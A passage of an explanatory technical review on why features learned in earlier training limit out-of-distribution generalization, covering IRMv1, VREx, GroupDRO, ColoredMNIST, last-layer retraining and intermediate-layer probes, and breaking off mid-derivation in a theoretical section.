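# Why pre-training features limit out-of-distribution performance, and whether later training can add missing ones

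## What do "feature", "pre-training" and "out-of-distribution" mean here?

Developers usually test a neural network on new examples from the same source as its training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means doing well on examples from a different source, such as scans from a hospital that supplied no training images, or photographs of cows on a beach when nearly every cow in the training set stood in a pasture. (A "distribution" is how often each combination of input and label occurs.) Researchers have proposed many training objectives to improve OOD generalization. Some argue that these objectives mostly rearrange what a network has already learned, so the earlier training limits what later training can achieve. Papers differ in how they use a few of the key terms in this argument.

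### Features and environments

In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) write an image classifier as $f = w \circ \varphi$. The feature extractor $\varphi$, which they call the featurizer, is all the layers below the last. The last layer, $w$, is a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the outputs of $\varphi$ and turns it into a prediction.

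A feature is one of those numbers, treated as a function of the input image. The network computes it in a form that a simple classifier can use to predict the label. One feature might be large for images with horns, and another for images with a lot of green. The representation is the set of all features that reach the last layer.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It adjusts $\varphi$ and $w$ together to make the average loss on the training data as small as possible:

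$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the prediction $f(x_i)$ is from the label $y_i$. ERM pools all the examples and takes no account of where each one came from.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argued that pooling throws away useful information. They keep the data in separate environments, which are sets of examples whose distributions differ. Suppose that cows stand in green pastures in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries, but it varies, and the variation is a clue that it may break somewhere else. The green background is a spurious feature: it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes in other environments. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, with the same relation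 to the label everywhere. If $L_e(f)$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the goal is to minimize

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{all}} L_e(f)$$

which is the loss in the worst environment, including environments from which nobody has collected data. No one can compute that maximum. Every OOD objective is a stand-in for it, built from the training environments.

ERM can favor a spurious feature even when it works as intended. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with three variables, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. But when the noise in $X_1$ and $Y$ has a variance of 10, a regression on both variables puts a weight of about 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$, because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ more precisely under those conditions. When the noise shrinks, the best weights shift back toward $X_1$. More data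 of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that infinitely many data-generating processes can agree within a fixed tolerance on the training data and diverge arbitrarily beyond it.

### ColoredMNIST

Much of the evidence comes from an artificial test that Arjovsky and colleagues built out of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to say whether a digit is below 5 or not. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, and flipped that label at random in 25% of cases. Then they colored the digit red or green according to the final label, with exceptions at a rate that depends on the environment. The result is this:

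| | Training environment A | Training environment B | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Color agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Color is the better guide in both training environments, so ERM comes to rely on it. A model that went by color alone would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test, far worse than tossing a coin, because the test reverses the rule. The ERM networks scored 87.4% and 17.1%. (Shape and color together support no more than 85% in training, so the surplus presumably comes from memorizing individual images.)

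A model that relies on what stays constant has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. The random flips don't depend on the image, so even a model that identified every digit correctly would disagree with a quarter of the labels. A model that reversed the training relationship between color and label would score 90% in the test, but nothing in the training environments supports that rule. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on gray images, so that it could not use color, it reached 73.0%. Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers change the rates. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), for example, has color agreeing with the label 90% and 60% of the time in training.

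### What three OOD objectives reward

An OOD objective adds a penalty to the ERM loss, or puts a worst case in place of the average. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, boil ColoredMNIST down to two bits, shape and color, each of which is +1 or −1 like the label. That makes it possible to compare objectives by hand. Take the squared loss, ½(prediction − label)², and two candidate predictors, 0.7 × color and 0.5 × shape. These are the multiples that ERM would arrive at if it had only the one bit to work with. Their losses are:

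| | 0.7 × color | 0.5 × shape |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment A | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Training environment B | 0.185 | 0.375 |
| Test environment | 1.305 | 0.375 |

By the standard of ERM color wins, with a training total of 0.51 against 0.75.

IRMv1 is the practical version of Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM). The full IRM problem is to find a representation on which one and the same last layer is optimal in every training environment. That is a hard nested optimization, so IRMv1 substitutes a penalty:

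$$\min_{\varphi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[L_e(\varphi)+\lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}L_e(w\cdot\varphi)\big|^2\Big]$$

In this formula, $\varphi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how the loss in environment $e$ would change if the output were scaled up or down slightly. For the color predictor, it is 0.07 in environment A, where color is right 80% of the time and the output is overconfident, and −0.07 in environment B, where color is right 90% of the time and the output is underconfident. For the shape predictor, it is zero in both. IRMv1 therefore favors predictors that rescaling would not improve in any training environment.

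VREx, or variance risk extrapolation, comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). It penalizes the spread of the losses:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{e}L_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(L_1(f),\dots,L_m(f)\big)$$

This objective rewards equal performance across environments, even if that means doing worse in the easiest one. The color predictor's losses have a variance of 0.0049 and the shape predictor's have a variance of zero, so the shape predictor scores better only when $\beta$ exceeds about 49. Large weights are also normal in practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports trying values from 50 to 5,000 for both IRMv1 and VREx on ColoredMNIST.

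GroupDRO is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss on the worst of several groups of data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(f)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. A lot depends on how one draws the groups. If they are simply the two training environments, color still wins, 0.325 against 0.375, and on the real images this version scored only 22.3% in the test, against 68.7% for VREx and 66.9% for IRMv1. Sagawa and colleagues instead make one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Images whose color contradicts their label then form groups of their own. On those the color predictor has a loss of 1.445, and shape wins easily. The catch is that somebody has to know the spurious attribute and mark it in the training data.

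The ColoredMNIST scores are also inflated, because researchers commonly choose the settings for this test by looking at performance in the test environment, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes. When the VREx researchers chose settings on the training environments alone, using the version of ColoredMNIST in the DomainBed benchmark suite, ERM got 52.0%, IRMv1 51.8% and VREx 52.1%.

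Satisfying IRM's penalty does not guarantee that a model uses the right feature. Kamath and colleagues change the rates so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and color 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The linear form of IRM, which IRMv1 approximates, then has a test loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor. GroupDRO can fail when a large network fits every training example, because the worst-group loss is then about as close to zero as the average loss and there is nothing left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues tested both methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either one. GroupDRO did much better than ERM once they kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, GroupDRO reached 86.7%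 and ERM 37.8%. When training stopped early, the figures were 88.3% and 25.0%.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, trace how reliance on a spurious feature changes as the penalty grows. In their small models, VREx reduces this reliance gradually but leaves some at any finite penalty strength. Under IRMv1 the reliance can fall unsteadily, and under GroupDRO it may get stuck at a plateau. Their analysis covers how much weight a known feature gets and deliberately leaves out how a network discovers features. An objective could set that weight well and still be unable to produce a missing feature.

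### Testing what a representation contains

Researchers usually test whether a feature is missing by freezing the feature extractor and training a new linear classifier on its output. This is called linear probing, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced as a way to inspect a network's layers. Last-layer retraining is much the same operation, used for a practical purpose. It refits the final layer, usually on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Full fine-tuning updates every layer, which can adapt features to the new task but can also damage them, as *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) argues.

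One can also use an OOD objective on frozen features. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses IRMv1, VREx and GroupDRO as baselines to fit a single direction in a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes before producing its output. Used this way, an objective can only reweight existing features. It is an open question what happens when training with the objective can change the whole network.

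Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, turn the probe into a definition. For a representation $\Phi$ and a distribution $P$, let

$$C_P^*(\Phi)=\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Phi(x),y)\big]$$

be the lowest expected loss that any linear classifier can reach with those features. Representation $A$ contains information not present in $B$ if $C_P^*(A\cup B)<C_P^*(B)$, that is, if a linear classifier on both together beats the best one on $B$ alone. Adding features can never raise the cost, since the classifier is free to give them zero weight. "Information" in this sense means information that a linear classifier can exploit. The restriction is there for a reason: the raw pixels already hold everything there is to know about the image, and a feature extractor earns its keep by putting that into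 usable form.

Whether one feature contains something another lacks depends on the distribution $P$. If color matched the label in every ColoredMNIST training image, a classifier using color would make no mistakes and shape could not improve on it, so by this definition shape would contain nothing that color lacks. With the same features but an environment where color matches the label half the time, color is useless and only shape predicts the label. Two representations can therefore be equivalent on the training distribution and perform very differently on another, which is why Zhang and Bottou expect a gain from joining the features of separately trained networks.

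The definition also allows a new classifier for each distribution, so a good probe score shows that a feature is available, but not that the network was using it, or using it correctly. For example, a probe trained on color alone in the ColoredMNIST test environment would score 90% there by reversing the sign, while the original color-based model scores 10%.

### Three things called pre-training

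In papers on OOD objectives, "pre-training" often means training with ERM on the same data before applying the OOD objective. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) varied this stage from 0 to 250 epochs (passes through the training data) before adding the penalty. Researchers pre-train this way because the penalties are hard to optimize from a random start. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, ERM pre-training takes up 400 of the 600 steps for IRMv1 and VREx on ColoredMNIST.

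Elsewhere, "pre-training" means training on a large general collection, such as the labeled photographs of ImageNet or the image-caption pairs behind models like CLIP. When the collection is that large, a test may not be out-of-distribution at all. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes "domain contamination", where the training data contain images in the same style as the test images, though not the test images themselves. A CLIP model trained only on natural photographs did significantly worse on artistic renditions. Coverage matters in such cases, meaning the extent to which the pre-training data contain, and the model has learned, the features that a later task needs.

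For a language model, pre-training is the long first phase of learning to predict the next piece of text, before any training on instructions or rewards. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment on a model trained on text of low diversity, in which researchers froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on diverse text. This did not fix the model's failures, which suggests that the frozen layers lacked the features it needed.

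These uses of "pre-training" are not interchangeable because they involve different data. ERM epochs on ColoredMNIST expose a network to the same colors that it must learn to ignore under the later objective. Web pre-training uses different and much more varied data, from which a model may learn the useful feature long before anyone thinks of the task. A performance ceiling found after 200 epochs on colored digits may therefore be absent or different in a large pre-trained model.

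### The claim

This report examines the claim that an OOD objective mostly changes the weight of features that earlier training has put into the representation, and rarely creates new ones. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this claim for IRMv1 in a small convolutional network. If it holds more widely, the first phase of training limits how well the network can perform OOD. The network may still fall short of that limit, because correct features are necessary but not sufficient, as Aguilar and colleagues found in a controlled study. A poor OOD score alone doesn't identify the cause. The network may have the needed feature and not use it, it may never have learned the feature, or later training may have destroyed it. A probe on data from the new environment can detect an unused feature. Distinguishing the other two cases also requires probing the network as it was before the later training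 began.

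## Are the useful features missing, or present but unused?

In 2022, two research teams presented evidence that networks that fail out-of-distribution often have the features they need. Both teams trained a network with ERM, froze everything below the last layer, and refitted that layer with help from data outside the training distribution. Accuracy rose sharply even though the features hadn't changed. Later studies confirm much of this, but they also describe cases where refitting the last layer is far from enough, and some where a useful feature is present partway through the network but lost before the last layer.

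### Letting the last layer see the test environment

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) investigated whether a network's poor OOD performance comes from its features or its last layer. They used image collections from the DomainBed benchmark, where each environment is a different style or source of picture. For example, Office-Home has artworks, clip art, product shots and ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

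They took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pre-trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it with ERM on all but one environment and froze its features. Then they fitted a new linear classifier to those features using every environment, including the held-out one. They call this "cheating" because the benchmark forbids training on the test environment, though they still scored the classifier on images that weren't used to train it. For comparison, they also trained a whole network on all the environments, which effectively removes the distribution shift.

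Refitting the last layer raised accuracy to some 10 to 15 percentage points above the state of the art. It could not have helped that much if ERM had failed to learn the necessary features. The refitted classifier usually came close to the network trained on all the data and sometimes beat it, though on a few environments it fell about 5 points short. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested whether a large pre-trained network already computes so many features that a linear classifier can do well on any task. They refitted the classifier on the ImageNet features alone, before any fine-tuning, and this did not reliably give good results. ERM on the training environments must therefore have added something that was also needed in the new environment.

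They conclude that the bottleneck is "robust regression", which here means finding weights for existing features that will hold up in an unseen environment. Their own attempt at this, domain-adjusted regression (DARE), solves

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{e}\mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\ell(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\ y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1}\ \text{ for every } e$$

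where $x$ is now the vector of frozen features, $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are its mean and covariance in environment $e$, $\beta$ is the set of weights, and $k$ is the number of classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ puts the features from every environment on a common scale and removes the correlations among them. The constraint makes the classifier give all classes equal probability at an environment's average feature vector, so that a shift in the average doesn't favor any class. Nobody knows the covariance of an unseen environment in advance, so DARE uses the average of the training adjustments there.

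On Office-Home, DARE beat ERM on the same frozen features by about 3 points in each of the four environments (64.7% against 61.4% on artworks, for example). Having labels from the test environment gave a far larger gain.

Existing OOD objectives also did better on frozen features than when training whole networks. Earlier researchers had found IRM and GroupDRO 5 to 10 points behind ERM on some environments of DomainNet, another of the collections. When Rosenfeld and colleagues used IRM only to fit a classifier on frozen features, it scored 60.9% on DomainNet's clip art, against 57.6% for ERM. They infer that such objectives, when they work, most likely do so by finding a better linear classifier. The IRM penalty itself may contribute little to this gain, since a version of ERM that corrects only for the different sizes of the environments reached 61.0%, and IRM's accuracy appeared to fall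 as the penalty grew.

### Deep feature reweighting

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies a different kind of shift, in which a spurious feature predicts the label in training but not afterwards. Its main example is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images, or 95% of them. The usual metric is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

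A network with ImageNet weights, fine-tuned on these images with ERM, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues put the same test birds on a plain gray background, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. They then removed every mismatched image from the training set, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%, but accuracy on gray backgrounds was still 94%. The network could tell the birds apart, but its predictions often depended on the background. Its output for a whole image was also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions are nearly separate, new weights should be able to increase the bird's contribution and reduce the background's.

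Their method for doing so is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which starts with ordinary ERM training on the full, unbalanced training set. The researchers then discard the last layer and run a small held-out dataset through the rest of the network to collect its features. They cut the held-out data down so that every group has as many examples as the smallest one, and the background no longer predicts the bird. They fit a logistic regression on these features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, then repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

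Worst-group accuracy improved on all four of their benchmarks:

| | ERM | ERM, then DFR | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The spurious features are the background in Waterbirds, the person's gender in CelebA (only 1% of the training images show blond men), negation words in MultiNLI, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims in CivilComments. DFR roughly matches GroupDRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. But on the training mix of groups, DFR lowers average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the spurious feature is informative there.

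In a variant of the experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained feature extractors on data with no minority-group examples and used minority-group examples only to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, which is even stronger evidence that the useful features were present but unused.

GroupDRO changes the entire network, so it might have learned better features as well as better weights. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by applying DFR to both ERM and GroupDRO networks. On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer raised the ERM network's score from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the GroupDRO network's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no robustness method they tried beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points once both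 had a refitted last layer. Refitting also didn't improve the best GroupDRO networks, except on a satellite dataset whose test images came from later years. GroupDRO had already found nearly the best weights for its features, and those features were no better than ERM's.

### Which stage of training supplied the features?

The networks in these image experiments began with ImageNet weights, so "ERM learns the features" could refer to two different stages of training. Kirichenko and colleagues ran DFR with each stage left out in turn. These are the worst-group accuracies:

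| Training of the feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then ERM on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ERM on the dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the useful features come from ImageNet. The dataset has fewer than 5,000 training images, which Kirichenko and colleagues think is too few to learn a good feature extractor from scratch. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence about what ERM learns when there is a spurious feature, even though the dataset is one of the most widely used to test this. On CelebA, most of the useful features come from training on the dataset itself.

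Izmailov and colleagues looked at many more starting points, training 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, and the relationship was close to linear. The best was ConvNext Large, a more modern network that had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. It reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA using only ERM and a refitted last layer. A similar ConvNext scored 94% on Waterbirds without training on it, and 94.3% after training on it. That isn't very surprising, because the larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird types. For this reason, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning. On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, training on the dataset improved the features of every model they tried.

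Other training choices mattered less, or in a different way. GroupDRO needs a strong penalty on the size of the weights to work well, but this penalty mostly affected the last layer. On CelebA, the ERM network without such a penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it. Learning rates may be an exception. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that high learning rates lead networks to use invariant features more.

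### Where refitting falls short

Refitting the last layer is not always enough, as the language-model experiment from *Facts in Stats* showed. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) report gaps of 3 and 9 points between refitting and training a network directly on balanced data. They also construct a counterexample to the view that ERM learns enough.

The size of the gap depends on how closely the spurious feature tracks the label. Kirichenko and colleagues show this on a version of ColoredMNIST with five classes and five colors, using a small network with no pre-training. When color and label were unrelated in training, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. The other results were:

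| Training images whose color matches the class | ERM | ERM, then DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

Refitting recovers almost everything when the color match is 95% or lower. Above 95%, the gap grows to 14 and then 17 points. The network still learns a good deal about the digits' shapes, but its features are clearly worse than those of a network that could not rely on color.

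In the same study, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs (ImageNet) classified objects by shape in 21.4% of cases when shape and texture conflicted. Refitting its last layer on images with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. A whole network trained on a mixture of normal and altered images reached only 34.7%, so part of the difference comes from the data rather than the frozen features.

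Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in their data have a colored patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. (Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group.) These are the accuracies by group:

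| | ERM | ERM, then DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Accuracy on the group that ERM handled worst rose by 21 points, but benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group, at 77.7%. Some of this is probably due to a shift in the decision threshold. The training set has more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the refitting data has equal numbers, so the refitted classifier is more likely to call a lesion malignant. Under ERM, a patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so patches can't have been the main cause of errors on those lesions.

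Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image activate individual neurons in the final representation. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and DFR could keep the lesion neurons and give the patch neurons a weight of zero. But a third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and DFR kept some of these. A linear classifier can only scale such a neuron, so it can't separate the two responses unless another neuron happens to cancel the patch response. Le and colleagues warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. If mixed neurons are common, though, "present but unused" is too simple, because a feature can be present in a form that no choice of classifier weights will isolate.

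### Features that disappear before the last layer

All of these experiments read features from the end of the network. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tried the earlier layers too. If $r_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for image $x$, they fit

$$\mathrm{ILC}_l(x)=W_l\,r_l(x)+b_l$$

with the network frozen, choose the layer that does best on validation data from the new distribution, and discard all the layers above it. When they had plenty of data from the new distribution to fit the classifier, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last one by 16.8 points on a colored-digit dataset and by 6.3 points on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with more than one spurious attribute. On Waterbirds the two were practically level, at 94.0% and 93.9%. With vision transformers, a different type of network, the differences on three datasets ranged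 from −0.2 to +1.3 points.

Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before it, so the last layer can't contain information that the earlier ones lacked. If a linear classifier does better on an earlier layer, then the later layers have either discarded something useful or put it into a form that a linear classifier can't use. Uselis and Oh got similar results with non-linear classifiers, which suggests that at least some of the information is lost. By the definition used here, such a feature is missing from the representation, even though the network computes it in an earlier layer.

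Earlier layers had a larger advantage when data from the new distribution was scarce. With 3% of that data or less, the advantage was 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 27 on MultiCelebA. Uselis and Oh also fitted the classifiers on the original training data alone, using the new distribution only to choose the layer and settings. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was then 56.0% from the last layer and 82.0% from the best earlier one. They suggest that the final features are too specialized to the training set, possibly because the network has memorized the few minority examples in it. Consistent with this, they found that test images from minority groups lie unusually far from training images of the same group in the final representation, and that this effect is weaker in earlier layers.

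Other results suggest that the last layer is usually the best single layer to search for useful features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, pooled the features from all layers, selected the most useful ones with balanced data, and refitted a classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with DFR on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) and on HAM10000, another set of skin images (69.7% versus 67.3%), though the HAM10000 difference is within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds it was lower (90.9% versus 92.8%). Most of the features they selected came from late layers.

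Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained more of the network from scratch on the small balanced dataset. Retraining the last two layers instead of one left the Waterbirds result at 93.1%, and retraining the whole network lowered it to 35.6%. This doesn't contradict Uselis and Oh, because retraining upper layers means learning many new weights from a few hundred images, whereas a classifier on an earlier layer replaces the upper layers with a single linear one.

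### What a probe can and cannot show

DFR and the classifiers on earlier layers are all linear probes. They need labeled data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. When Uselis and Oh refitted the last layer for Waterbirds on the original training data, worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 93.9% when they used data from the new distribution with the same features. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that anyone could find the right weights without such data.

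The data should also be new to the network. On CelebA, DFR reached 88.3% with held-out data but 80.7% with a balanced subset of the images used to train the feature extractor. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the extractor has already adapted to the minority images in that subset, so their features no longer resemble those of unseen minority images.

A high score may also have little to do with what the network learned about the feature being tested. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this with images made of two halves. The top half shows a 0 or a 1 and is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and, depending on the version, shows one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. As a control, they trained a network on the top halves only and then refitted its last layer on complete images. The earlier layers were never trained on a bottom half,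 but the network still reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Features learned for telling a 0 from a 1 evidently help somewhat in telling a coat from a dress.

When the top half matched the label in every training image, networks that had trained on complete images clearly beat the control on the digits (99% against 92%) but did no better than it on clothes and vehicles. A probe score above 90% on the clothes therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to recognize them, since it had learned nothing measurable beyond what carries over from the digits. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, these networks beat the control on all three versions.

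Low probe scores also need careful interpretation. The final representation of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while the balanced Waterbirds data has about 500 images, so the score depends on how researchers fit the probe. Without the penalty that sets weights to zero, DFR's score on Waterbirds drops from 92.9% to 87.7%, with the same features and data. The colored-digit results also show that a probe on the last layer can miss a feature that is still available in earlier layers. To establish that a network never learned a feature, researchers would have to probe those earlier layers too, with enough data to fit each probe properly.

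## Why do out-of-distribution objectives rarely learn new features?

GroupDRO trains every layer of a network, so it could in principle build features that ERM misses. Izmailov and colleagues used probes to check and found no sign that it had. Zhang and colleagues varied the starting point of training and found that the result depends heavily on it. Chen and colleagues then proved, for one OOD objective and a very small network, why this might happen.

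### Three starting points

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on ColoredMNIST with nine OOD methods. When they started from random weights, all nine failed at each of five penalty strengths. As is common for this test, the researchers chose the settings by test accuracy. Here are the test accuracies for six of the methods:

| | Random start | ERM start |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% |
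| VREx | 53.1% | 69.3% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 65.5% |
| CLOvE | 43.9% | 63.7% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% |

Fishr and IGA penalize differences between the environments' gradients, CLOvE penalizes confidence that doesn't match accuracy, and spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs. A network that had learned nothing would get about 50% accuracy, though one that mixed shape and color could score the same. When applied after some ERM epochs, five of the six methods came much closer to the 72.1% of a network trained without color, but IGA did not improve.

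The third starting point, meant to be perfect, was a network that had learned the task from images without color. The researchers continued its training on the colored images with six OOD objectives, each at the largest penalty weight they had considered. The network began to use color, and its test accuracy moved away from the starting value, whereas an objective that enforced invariance would have left the network nearly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a dilemma in which the penalties are too strong to optimize from scratch but too weak to keep a network at the right solution.

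### A model with two features

Chen and colleagues built a model simple enough to follow step by step. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has two patches, one of which is pure noise. The other is

$$x_1 = s\,y\,v_1 + c\,y\,v_2$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that stand for the invariant and the spurious feature. The sign $s$ is −1 with probability $\alpha$, in which case the invariant feature contradicts the label, and +1 otherwise. The sign $c$ is −1 with probability $\beta_e$, which differs between environments. With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta_e$ equal to 0.1 and 0.2, the model has the same statistics as ColoredMNIST, so it's convenient to call the features shape and color.

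The network has $m$ filters that count toward the label +1 and $m$ that count against it:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=\pm1}\frac{j}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big[\psi(w_{j,r}\cdot x_1)+\psi(w_{j,r}\cdot x_2)\big]$$

Here $w_{j,r}$ is a filter and $\psi$ is the activation function. Chen and colleagues fix the last layer at $\pm1/m$, so training changes only the filters. They measure how well the network has learned each feature by how far its filters have turned toward $v_1$ ($\gamma^{inv}$) or $v_2$ ($\gamma^{spu}$) since training began.

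### ERM learns both features

Theorem 4.1, which is about ERM, assumes a linear activation, $\psi(x)=x$, and two training environments in which shape and color both predict the label but color does so better on average. Given enough data, small starting weights, little noise and a suitable step size, both features converge with high probability, and color grows more than shape at every step.

The proof starts from the update for a single gradient step. For shape, it is

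$$\gamma^{inv}\ \leftarrow\ \gamma^{inv}+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{e}\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\frac{s_i}{1+\exp(y_i f(x_i))}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $n_e$ the number of examples in environment $e$. The update for color has $c_i$ in place of $s_i$. Each example therefore pushes a feature up if that feature agrees with the label and down if it doesn't, and examples that the network already gets right with confidence hardly count.

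Chen and colleagues then track the sum and the difference of the two updates. Examples where shape and color are both right, or both wrong, cancel out of the difference. This leaves the examples where only color is right (21.25% of the ColoredMNIST training images) and those where only shape is right (11.25%). The first group is larger, so the network learns color faster. As it does, it fits the first group better and the second group worse, which shrinks the difference between the updates. If the steps are small enough, the difference never changes sign.

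Chen and colleagues also derive the weights that training converges to, which for ColoredMNIST are 1.10 on shape and 1.73 on color. The shape weight equals $\ln 3$, the same weight ERM would give shape if there were no color. So in this model, ERM learns the invariant feature at full strength, and the network fails the test only because color's larger weight decides the prediction when color and shape disagree. This fits the evidence from last-layer retraining.

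### IRMv1 from scratch learns neither

Theorem 4.2 covers the same network trained with IRMv1 from random weights. It holds for any smooth activation function that meets certain bounds, and for any number of environments. If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large and the starting weights are small, then after a certain training time the penalty is close to zero even though the network has learned neither feature ($\gamma^{inv}$ and $\gamma^{spu}$ are also close to zero).

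The proof tracks the quantity that IRMv1 squares, which is the gradient with respect to the dummy multiplier:

$$C_e=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell'(y_i f(x_i))\;y_i f(x_i)$$

The network's output $f(x_i)$ is a factor in every term, so a network that outputs almost nothing has almost no penalty. If $\mathbf{c}$ is the list of these gradients, one for each environment, then it changes roughly as

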